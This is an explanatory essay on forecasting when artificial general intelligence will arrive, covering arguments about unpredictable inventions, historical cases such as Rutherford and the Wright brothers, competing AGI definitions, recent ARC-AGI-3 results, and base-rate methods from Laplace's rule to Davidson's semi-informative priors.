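# Forecasting AI timelines when the enabling innovations are unknown

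## Why unknown inventions make AI timelines hard to forecast

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated level of capability. Most attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work.

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, in large part because experts disagree about which inventions it still requires. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, groups expert opinion by what people think is still missing. Those who believe present methods need only more computing power and steady improvement expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think AI also needs a new architecture, or basic design, expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Those who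 think deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies today's AI, will hit fundamental limits expect AGI in the 2050s or later. Some sceptics add that present systems could not invent their own replacements, so people would have to.

An enabling innovation is an invention without which the forecast event cannot happen, or cannot happen so soon. Forecasters who give a late date because an enabling innovation is missing have to make some estimate of when it will arrive, usually without being able to describe it.

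### What a forecast contains

Suppose that a forecaster at the end of 2026 spreads her belief about AGI as in the table below. The numbers are invented.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance of AGI by the end of the period | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 20% | 20% | 4.4% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 40% | 5.6% |
| 2037–2046 | 20% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 2047–2066 | 20% | 80% | 3.4% |
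| After 2066, or never | 20% | – | – |

The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here the running total passes 50% about halfway through 2037–2046, so the median is roughly the end of 2041. Likewise, the 20th percentile is the end of 2031 and the 80th is the end of 2066. The last row, the tail, includes "never", so this forecast has no average date, which is one good reason to quote medians.

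The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Of 100 futures that match the table, 80 reach the end of 2031 without AGI, and 20 of those 80 get it in the next five years. The hazard for those five years is 25%, or about 5.6% a year. A constant yearly hazard *h* gives a chance of 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n* over *n* years. At 5% a year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, which matches the table's figure for the end of 2036. Some forecasting methods produce rates and others produce dates, so comparing their results requires this conversion.

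A median alone doesn't show most of this. A second forecaster might also have a median of 2041 but feel sure that AGI will come between 2039 and 2043. He would then give AGI no chance of arriving by the end of 2036, while she gives it 40%.

Forecasters are usually compared by their calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% happen about one time in five. Measuring calibration requires many settled forecasts, and there are none for AGI. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the arrival of AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, and a good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to a long and vague one. Even if AGI arrived in 2035, that would be little evidence of who was the better forecaster between one who had given a 40% chance of AGI by then and one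 who had given 70%.

Forecasters can estimate the numbers using an inside view or an outside view. With the inside view, they start from the details of the case, such as what current systems fail at, which lines of research might fix those failures, and how much money is going in. With the outside view, they set those details aside and look at how often, or how quickly, comparable things have happened before. The comparable cases are the reference class, and the frequency among them is the base rate.

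The inside view uses more information than the outside view, but it can easily mislead forecasters, because a plan in which every listed step looks feasible still omits the steps that nobody thought to list. The outside view accounts for such surprises without identifying them, because past projects had surprises too. However, forecasters have to choose which past projects are comparable, and they will disagree about that choice when the technology has no precedent. Missing inventions weaken the inside view most, because it depends on examining details, and forecasters can't examine the details of an invention that hasn't been conceived.

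### The argument from the wheel

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought this difficulty made it impossible to predict the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he argued against historicism, the belief that scholars can find laws of history and use them to foretell its course. He first published the work as journal articles in 1944 and 1945. In the preface to the later book, he conceded that the articles had shown historicism to be a poor method without refuting it, and he offered a refutation. A commentary in Mises Wire gives it in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences the course of history; no rational method can predict the growth of knowledge; therefore no rational method can predict the course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Popper believed because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made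 it.

In *After Virtue*, the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold an example of Popper's. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then stops, aghast, realizing he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that consists in a radically new concept.

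MacIntyre used the word "radically" narrowly. It excludes a flying machine, because anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas. His claim also concerned only predictions with rational grounds, so lucky foretelling, such as Jules Verne writing about submarines before they were practical, does not count against it.

MacIntyre also argued from mathematical logic that the future of mathematics is unpredictable, and so is whatever depends on it. He reasoned that a program that could pick out which unproved statements mathematicians will prove within ten years would need a procedure for telling provable statements from the rest. The logician Alonzo Church had shown that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. On this view, nobody before the 1930s could have rationally predicted Alan Turing's theorem about computation, or the later work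 on computers that relied on it.

The argument from logic proves less than MacIntyre wanted. Church's result rules out a method that correctly determines, for every statement, whether it is provable. MacIntyre's program has to find only some of the provable statements, which doesn't require deciding all the others. A forecaster needs even less, because she only has to assign probabilities. She can give each of about a hundred conjectures a 30% chance of being proved within ten years and be well calibrated while being wrong about many of them.

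The wheel is a better argument because it shows that nobody can describe a radically new invention in advance, but a forecaster can still predict that a problem will be solved without describing the solution. The Stone Age forecaster could have said that within ten years someone would find a way for two people to move a load that now takes six. Both speakers already have every concept in that sentence. The forecaster could also have based the prediction on evidence, such as how many people were trying and how quickly the tribe had solved similar problems. A forecast of AGI has the same form, because AGI is defined by what the system can do, not by how it works.

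MacIntyre accepted that scholars can explain why discoveries are frequent in some periods and rare in others, and he traced that research back to Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. He would have resisted using such explanations to forecast discoveries, since he held that people can often explain afterwards what they could not have predicted. Still, if a field has produced solutions at a fairly steady rate, a forecaster can project that rate, with more confidence the steadier it has been.

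Unknown inventions still make forecasting harder. A forecaster cannot examine a missing solution to judge how hard it will be to find, and she can only estimate when a problem will be solved if somebody has noticed the problem.

### Known problems, unnoticed obstacles and unnoticed shortcuts

Unknown inventions make forecasting hard in different ways, depending on what is unknown. Sometimes researchers can name a problem and say what would count as solving it, but have no solution. A forecaster can then assign probabilities to the dates by which it might be solved. Other times, nobody has noticed an obstacle, which makes forecasts too early, or a shortcut, which makes them too late. Nobody can list these unknown unknowns, so a forecaster can only reserve some probability for them when she combines her results.

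Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in an address in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History reproduces the wording from the next day's *Times*. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the newspaper report and, by his own later account, soon thought of a shortcut. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off more, and the process would sustain itself. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934.

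Szilard's idea turned a shortcut no one had noticed into a known problem, which was to find an element that could sustain a chain reaction. The answer came from an experiment with another purpose. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann detected barium after bombarding uranium with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. A reactor first generated electricity in 1951. A forecaster in 1935 who knew of Szilard's idea could have estimated when someone would find a suitable element, but could hardly have predicted that the answer would be uranium fission.

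Rutherford looks more reasonable in the sources than in the common telling, where a great man is humbled within days. The physics blog Backreaction (2011), which quotes the report in *Nature* of 16 September, explains that he was discussing reactions triggered by the proton beam of a new accelerator built by John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton. That method was hopeless as a source of power, about as efficient, the blog suggests, as making antimatter at a particle laboratory and burning it in an engine. According to *Atomic Anatomy* in Science News, Rutherford also understood the nucleus's store of energy better than anyone and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

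His inside view of one method was sound. But his remark covered more than that method, so he is partly to blame for how others have quoted it. He also gave neither a date nor a probability, which makes the remark hard to score as a forecast.

Wilbur Wright's pessimism about flight grew out of obstacles that he had not expected. In the summer of 1901 he and his brother Orville tested a large glider in North Carolina. They had shaped its wings with the help of the published air-pressure tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, and the glider produced far less lift than the tables promised. Their method of balancing the machine, which was to twist the wings, sometimes lowered the wing that it should have raised. Wilbur went home discouraged and made a prediction, which has come down in three versions:

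- In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, which Aviation Quotations reprints, he recalled telling Orville that men would not fly for 50 years.
- In a written account, which the history page *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes, he recalled predicting that men would fly some day but "not be within our lifetime".
- Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission prints his version next to the one about a lifetime.

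Wilbur Wright was 34 in 1901, so "50 years" and "our lifetime" are roughly the same estimate. "A thousand years" is twenty times as long, and this more dramatic version is the least trustworthy. All three versions are recollections from after the brothers had succeeded.

Wilbur's prediction was badly wrong in every version. The brothers built a small wind tunnel, measured lift for themselves, and made a powered flight in December 1903. Wilbur was right that the problem was harder than he had first thought, but he had little basis for inferring that it would take most of a lifetime to solve. A newly discovered obstacle is a reason to move a forecast later, but it is weak evidence about how much later.

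In the second half of the Paris speech, Wilbur claimed that the shock had made him refrain from all prediction ever since. His own letters contradict this. On 1 January of the same year, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), he told his friend Chanute, an engineer, that he still held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also mocked French rivals who, two years before, had promised to surpass the Wrights within three months. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris. Whether that refuted the prediction depends on what counts as solving the problem of flight, which Wilbur did not define in the letter.

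### Why the stories do not give a rate

These cases are not a random sample, so we can't conclude from them that experts are usually too pessimistic about inventions. Writers repeat Rutherford's and Wilbur's remarks because events proved them wrong so quickly. The French promise of three months was just as wrong in the other direction, and hardly anyone quotes it.

Estimating how often experts are wrong when they declare an invention more than a lifetime away requires counting the correct declarations as well as the wrong ones. Suppose ten experts were wrong. The error rate would be 1% if 1,000 experts had made such declarations and 50% if only 20 had, but a book of famous blunders would contain the same ten stories either way. Estimating the rate therefore takes a collection of predictions that somebody assembled without knowing how they had turned out. Such collections exist for long-range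 technology forecasts.

A forecaster can estimate when AGI will arrive without describing the missing inventions. She starts by defining the event exactly, which avoids the trouble with Wilbur's five years, and listing what still seems to be missing. She then gets a first number from a base rate and works out dates for the breakthroughs on her list. Separately, she can use measured trends in AI, which already include the effects of past inventions, though getting from a trend to a date for AGI takes further assumptions. She can also ask experts. The record of earlier predictions helps her decide how much weight to give trends and judgment. She then combines the results, reserves some probability for what none of the methods covers, and revises her forecast as evidence arrives. She can compare the methods by using each one to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

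## Stating the event and listing what still seems to be missing

Forecasts of AGI often leave the event undefined, as Wilbur Wright's five-year prediction did. In September 2026 OpenAI declared the "AGI era" after its model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The same model scored 62.7% on the test-makers' own software, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that success on the test did not prove AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, said much the same in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The parties had never agreed on what AGI meant, so more data would not have ended the argument.

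### A target that someone can judge

A forecaster avoids this by deciding, before giving any number, what the system must do, how well it must do it and compared with whom, at what cost, and who will judge whether the system has succeeded. Three widely used targets differ on nearly all of these points.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the definition of AGI used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and skilled forecasters who answer regular surveys. A commercially available AI system counts as AGI if it meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The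 event happens when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, hosts a question on when the first general AI system will appear. To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which it exchanges text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It also has to reach set scores on a collection of exam questions and a collection of programming problems, and be able to control a robot that assembles a scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

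The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| | LEAP's AGI | Metaculus's general AI | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nearly all non-physical work | Conversation, exams, programming, model assembly | Coding inside an AI company |
| Cost | At most five times human labour | No limit | No stated limit |
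| Robotics | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Who decides | A majority of the panel | The developers' demonstration or credible statement; if people dispute it, a vote by the question's author and two experts | No named judge |

An AI company could have an Automated Coder while AI was still a poor lawyer, so that milestone will probably come before LEAP's AGI. Metaculus's event could come before or after the Automated Coder. Its exam and programming questions date from 2020 and 2021, and current models do very well on such material, so the model car may be the hardest condition. If so, the Metaculus date depends largely on progress in robotics.

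LEAP's definition is the most useful of the three for forecasting AGI because it covers most office and professional work, leaves out robotics and specifies who judges whether it has been met. The question is then whether more than half of LEAP's panel will agree by 31 December 2036 that such a system exists.

Some details of the wording could move the date by years. Fixing human performance at its 2025 level stops the bar from rising as professionals start to use AI. The word "every" means that a single occupation where AI falls short is enough to prevent the event. The 90% threshold is more lenient, since an AI that handled nine-tenths of a mathematician's tasks but not the most original tenth would pass. A system that a company uses only internally does not count, and the panel may take a while to agree about one that does. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article words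 the event differently, as outperforming "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That version sets a higher standard on a vaguer range of tasks, with no cost limit, so anyone who quotes LEAP's numbers should say which version they mean.

The cost limit also matters. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so a comparable limit for an AI, at five times that rate, would be about $64 a game. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is within that limit only if it covered at least 295 games, and the public part of the test has 25. But *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and another that it falls thirteenfold. At tenfold a year, a system that costs fifty times as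 much as a person would meet LEAP's limit a year later. The cost condition therefore probably delays the event by only a year or two.

### What researchers say is missing

With the event fixed, a forecaster can list what current systems still lack. Five prominent answers date from 2025.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel named continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job, as a missing capability. He compared current AI to a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt, then passes written notes to the next. No student learns to play, however good the notes are. A human employee becomes valuable after months of corrections and small discoveries, while a language model starts each session with the same abilities.

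Yann LeCun, who left Meta that year to start a company, thinks AI lacks world models, meaning internal models that predict what will happen if the system takes a given action. He expects machines to learn them mainly from video and other sensory data, and considers predicting text a dead end for this purpose.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for ten thousand hours and wins contests, but has less talent for other work than a classmate who practised for a hundred. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research.

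Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suspected that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He also wanted companies to push scaling as far as it will go, and acknowledged that scaling alone might be enough.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different learning algorithm than the one behind language models, closer to the one the human brain uses. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating human writing, whereas humanity built its science and technology without anyone to copy.

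These answers overlap. A single discovery about how to learn a lot from a little experience might provide continual learning, better generalisation and a brain-like algorithm. A forecaster who counted them as three separate breakthroughs, each with its own delay, would then predict too late a date. The choice of event can also shorten the list. If LeCun is right that machines learn too little about the physical world from text, that is a serious obstacle to a household robot but a smaller one to AGI as LEAP defines it, which includes no physical tasks.

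The best-known survey on whether current AI approaches lack something needed for AGI comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which published its report in March 2025. The panel polled 475 people, mostly academic researchers, and 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

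That result is weaker evidence than people often claim. The question had no date and no numerical probabilities, so the answers don't show that the respondents thought AGI was far away. Someone who expected one more breakthrough in 2027 and AGI in 2029 would have answered "unlikely". The respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach, and they answered before any of the 2026 models existed.

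### Whether existing methods are enough

Others think that nothing fundamental is missing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. The best evidence for this view is that past progress has seldom depended on single breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and attribute this mostly to many small changes. They also think developers may get around an expected shortage of good training data by training models on data the models generate through practice in simulations and the real world.

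This evidence is incomplete because a threefold yearly gain in efficiency means reaching a known level of capability with fewer resources. Many small improvements could keep delivering such gains without ever producing an ability that no system has had. Genewein and colleagues think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, or the current approach might reach its limits by then.

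Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new method. In late 2024 companies began to release reasoning systems, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. A year later ARC Prize (2025) ranked these with the invention of large language models, but said in the same article that AGI still needed new ideas. People who see reasoning systems as more of the same can say that scaling has worked so far, while those who see them as a breakthrough can say that scaling alone had stopped producing progress until they were invented. A forecaster can avoid this dispute by setting a cut-off date and asking whether methods already public at the end of 2026 would be enough for AGI.

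### The objection to "we just need X"

Someone who lists what AI still lacks may be tempted to think AGI will follow soon after the last item is achieved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, debated this kind of reasoning in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Benson-Tilsen wanted to show that AGI within ten years is not extremely likely. He thinks people trying to reduce the risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes that soon. Demski largely agreed with AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and find the missing ideas themselves.

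Benson-Tilsen had set out his objection two years earlier, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). People say "we just need X", where X might be memory or planning. Then a paper describes a system that does something called X, and they cross X off their list. But that system may have little except the name in common with the general ability they had in mind. For example, a program that stores and searches old conversations has a kind of memory, but a person's memory also involves noticing what is worth remembering and later recognising that it applies to a problem that looks quite different.

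In the debate that followed the exchange, one participant proposed that software able to generate three-dimensional scenes and run them forward in time was one of the last few pieces needed for AGI, because people imagine possible futures in a similar way. Benson-Tilsen answered that most of the power of human imagination comes from elsewhere. Scientists, for example, notice an anomaly, look closer, and build a better way of representing what they are studying, none of which a scene generator does.

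Demski's own candidate for the bottleneck was world models. He thought that searching through possible actions, as a chess program searches through moves, could probably work on real problems wherever neural networks supply a good enough model of the situation, though nobody had yet tried this at a large scale. Game-playing programs give some support to the idea that a piecemeal system can be enough, because engineers reached the target in both chess and Go before anyone had the general version of the missing ability. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using hand-made rules for judging positions and a very large search. AlphaGo mastered Go about four years before MuZero, a more general program that learned the rules for itself.

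Benson-Tilsen replied that these are narrow tasks, where we should expect specialised engineering to win. He has a point when the target is as broad as "every non-physical occupation". But his own standard for AGI is higher than LEAP's. He means a system that works out how to work things out, then uses what it learns to reshape the world as humanity has. LEAP's AGI could lack the most original tenth of each job, so it could arrive first even if he is right about everything else.

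He also objected to forecasts that give a high chance of AGI before about 2030 and then drop sharply. He accepted that the hazard rate might be high now and fall as the years pass without AGI, but argued that the fall should be gradual because new ideas and new money take varying lengths of time to have an effect. A sharp drop would be reasonable only if the forecaster had one specific method in mind and good reason to think that nothing similar would work if it failed. He said he had never heard anyone give such a reason.

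### A missing ability that arrived within months

For each item on her list, a forecaster can ask what she could observe that would show it is needed, and whether AI has already acquired something similar without a new idea. ARC-AGI-3 is a good case for the second question, because experts treated it as a measure of something AI lacked, and scores on it then changed very quickly.

In each game the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize designed the games to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. The score compares how many actions an AI and first-time human players use on each level, and 100% means the AI completed every level at least as efficiently as the humans. When the test came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. The Decoder reported that the test's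 creators took this as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Other setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% with two memory settings; 95.4% with Schema |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% with OpenAI's memory features |

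Some of the early failure came from the harness, the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games nearly tripled.

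Zeng, Wang and colleagues got much further without retraining any model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes their harness, Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. Schema scored 95.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 99% with two models from Anthropic. The team reran low-scoring games with a second model or a stronger setting and kept the better result, which raises the scores slightly. Even so, models already available in July could do most of what the test required once they had a harness that let them write down and test a theory.

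In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. Better memory features can't explain that gain, so training must have improved the model itself. OpenAI has published almost nothing about how. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "years of research and big bets" in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which would describe nearly any recent model. ARC Prize could see only the results in the model's notes, where Astra had invented a shorthand for the position of objects, the rules they followed and the moves it planned. With the memory features on, it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models of this kind, felt vindicated, but said nobody knew how robust the ability was or how the system worked.

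Open entries to the foundation's competition reveal more about methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a freely available Chinese model that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics processor. The agent learned each game only by keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never changed in response to the test games. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

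Known techniques therefore beat ARC-AGI-3 in the cases where outsiders can inspect the methods, but the techniques behind Astra's jump are undisclosed. Anyone who had listed "learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment" as missing in March, and allowed five years for the necessary breakthrough, would have been badly wrong. But the games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

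### Testing each item

The table below applies both questions to the items from 2025. The observations are proposals, and each needs a comparison, because we can't tell from a failure alone whether an AI needs a new idea or only more training.

| Item | What would show that it is needed | Has something similar fallen without a known new idea? |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Over six months in one job, an AI with excellent notes stops improving while a new human employee keeps getting better, and larger models do not narrow the gap | Partly: agents learned new games from their own notes, within hours |
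| World models | In unfamiliar work settings AI keeps misjudging the effects of its actions, and a system built around prediction does clearly better with similar resources | Partly: in small games with fixed rules |
| Better generalisation | Each new skill needs its own training, and tenfold more computation barely helps on tasks that nobody trained for | Partly: ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, though companies may have trained on similar ones |
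| A different learning algorithm | Existing methods stall in fields with little written material, while a new algorithm does not | Unclear: the games were new, but the models had already learned from human text |
| Original concepts | With only the physics known before general relativity, an AI cannot find the theory, however much computation it uses | Partly: AI has proved famous conjectures that people had already stated |

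The last row replaces Hassabis's "one or two more breakthroughs", which nobody can test until someone says what they are. Hassabis himself suggested the experiment with general relativity. Mathematics already provides some evidence on originality. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude, and the foundation's view that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once people have formalised them. Choosing the problem and inventing the concepts to state it require a different ability. ARC Prize plans to target this "invention gap" with its next test, due in early 2027.

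For LEAP's event, continual learning looks like the most important item on the list. Nearly every occupation depends on knowledge people pick up over months at a particular workplace, so an AI without continual learning or a substitute for it would fall short across most of the economy. Notes and files were a good enough substitute in games that last a few hours, but no result so far shows whether they would be enough for a job. Original concepts matter less here, since few occupations use them in more than a tenth of their tasks.

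## Starting from base rates

Before estimating when AI will gain the abilities it lacks, a forecaster can ask how likely she would think AGI was if she knew only that people have been trying to build it since a certain year and have not yet succeeded.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed a similar problem. He asked what chance someone should give to a sunrise tomorrow if all he knows about the universe is that the sun has risen every day so far. The observed frequency is 100%, but that would be a far too confident estimate if he has seen only two days. For AGI the observed frequency is zero, and it would be just as rash to conclude that AGI is impossible.

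Laplace assumed that every day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In a game that gives his formula without calculus, a player draws a random number between 0 and 1 to stand for the unknown chance. Each year, the player draws another number, and the year is a success if the new number is lower than the first one. After *n* failures, the first number is the lowest of the *n* + 1 drawn. The next year is a success only if its number is the lowest of all *n* + 2. The new number is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 2 places in the order, so the chance of success is 1/(*n* + 2).

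If there have been some successes, the chance of success on the next trial is (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). This is the same as starting the count with one success and one failure, which are called virtual observations.

Historians usually date the field of AI to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. If 2026 ends without AGI, the field will have gone 70 years without it, so the rule gives AGI a 1/72 chance of arriving in 2027, a 1/73 chance in 2028 if it hasn't arrived by then, and so on. The chance of no AGI from 2027 through 2036 is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

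This figure is too high because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. At the end of 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 1957 and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. It would have given the same chances for a ladder to the moon. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each trial, rising to 99% with monthly trials and falling to 83% with two-year trials.

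Whether a trial is a year or a month hardly matters any more, as monthly trials also give about 12% for 2036. But that is only because so many trials have failed that, under the rule, AGI would very probably have arrived already. The rule gave 70 years without AGI a chance of just 1 in 71, which is a good reason not to trust its forecast for the next ten.

### Davidson's four inputs

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), kept Laplace's structure but replaced the starting value of one half. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and had since received one letter a year, giving the number of AI researchers, the amount of computation they used, and the news that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what that person should believe about when AGI would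 arrive. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

His method needs four inputs. The first is a start date, before which failures don't count. He mostly used 1956. The second is the definition of a trial, which in the simplest version is one calendar year. The third is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds, which expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried. His central value for this was 1/300.

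The last input is the number of virtual successes, which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. With first-trial probability *p*, *v* virtual successes and *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/*p* + *n*/*v*). Suppose *p* is 1/100 and 50 years go by without success. The yearly chance then falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson thought 1/600 was an overreaction, because 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1%. He thought 1/105 would make sense only for someone who had been very sure from the start how difficult the problem was. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and used 1 for most of the report.

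With one virtual success, the yearly chances of failure cancel as they did for Laplace, and the chance of success within the next *m* trials is

*m* / (1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1).

For *p* = 1/300, *n* = 70 and *m* = 10, this is 10/379, or about 2.6% by the end of 2036. The table below repeats the calculation for other values of *p*. It also gives the results as of the end of 2020, with 64 failures and 16 years to go, which match the figures in the report.

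| First-trial probability | Years from 1956 for an even chance of AGI | AGI by end of 2036, seen from end of 2020 | AGI by end of 2036, seen from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The central figure fell from 4.2% to 2.6% in six years almost entirely because fewer years remain before the deadline. The yearly chance barely moved, from 1/364 to 1/370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns very little from a few more years without it.

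Seventy years of failed attempts are weak evidence that AGI is far off. Davidson tested this by moving the start date back to 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work. If ancient years count as much as modern ones, the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated in 2020, drops to about 0.2%. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so he also weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress. The seven millennia before 1956 then amounted to only 140 to 220 modern years, and the central estimate fell from 4.2% to about 3%. To get a figure below 1%, a forecaster has to believe that, before work began, AGI looked likely to take a thousand years or more.

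### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input. Davidson estimated it using base rates from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Weight he gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
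| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | Some |
| Other ambitious technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | At most 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 great advances, which took a median of 75 years. His *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary, gives examples such as antibiotics. Treatments for infection were primitive in 1900, and by 1962 most of today's classes of antibiotics were on the market. At face value, that median implies a first-trial probability of 1/76. But a list of great advances leaves out the projects that failed, so he lowered the estimate to a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

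The second class has perhaps two members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two events in 10,000 years would make the yearly chance tiny, but he again assumed that such events are more likely when technology is advancing quickly. That gave a chance between 1/130 and 1/40 for 1957. AGI is only one form the next revolution could take, so its own chance must be lower.

The third class is a check on whether the method predicts too many breakthroughs. A commenter on the forum version, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, or medicine that extends lives faster than people age. Davidson agreed. If researchers are pursuing ten such technologies and each gets a generous probability, the method predicts a revolution every few years, a rate never seen in history.

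He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability. He called all the arguments for it fairly weak, and said that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's popular explainer, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which was his probability of AGI by 2036.

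### Counting research and computation instead of years

If each calendar year is one trial, a year with ten people working on the problem counts as much as a year with ten thousand. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far. Under this definition, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI needs.

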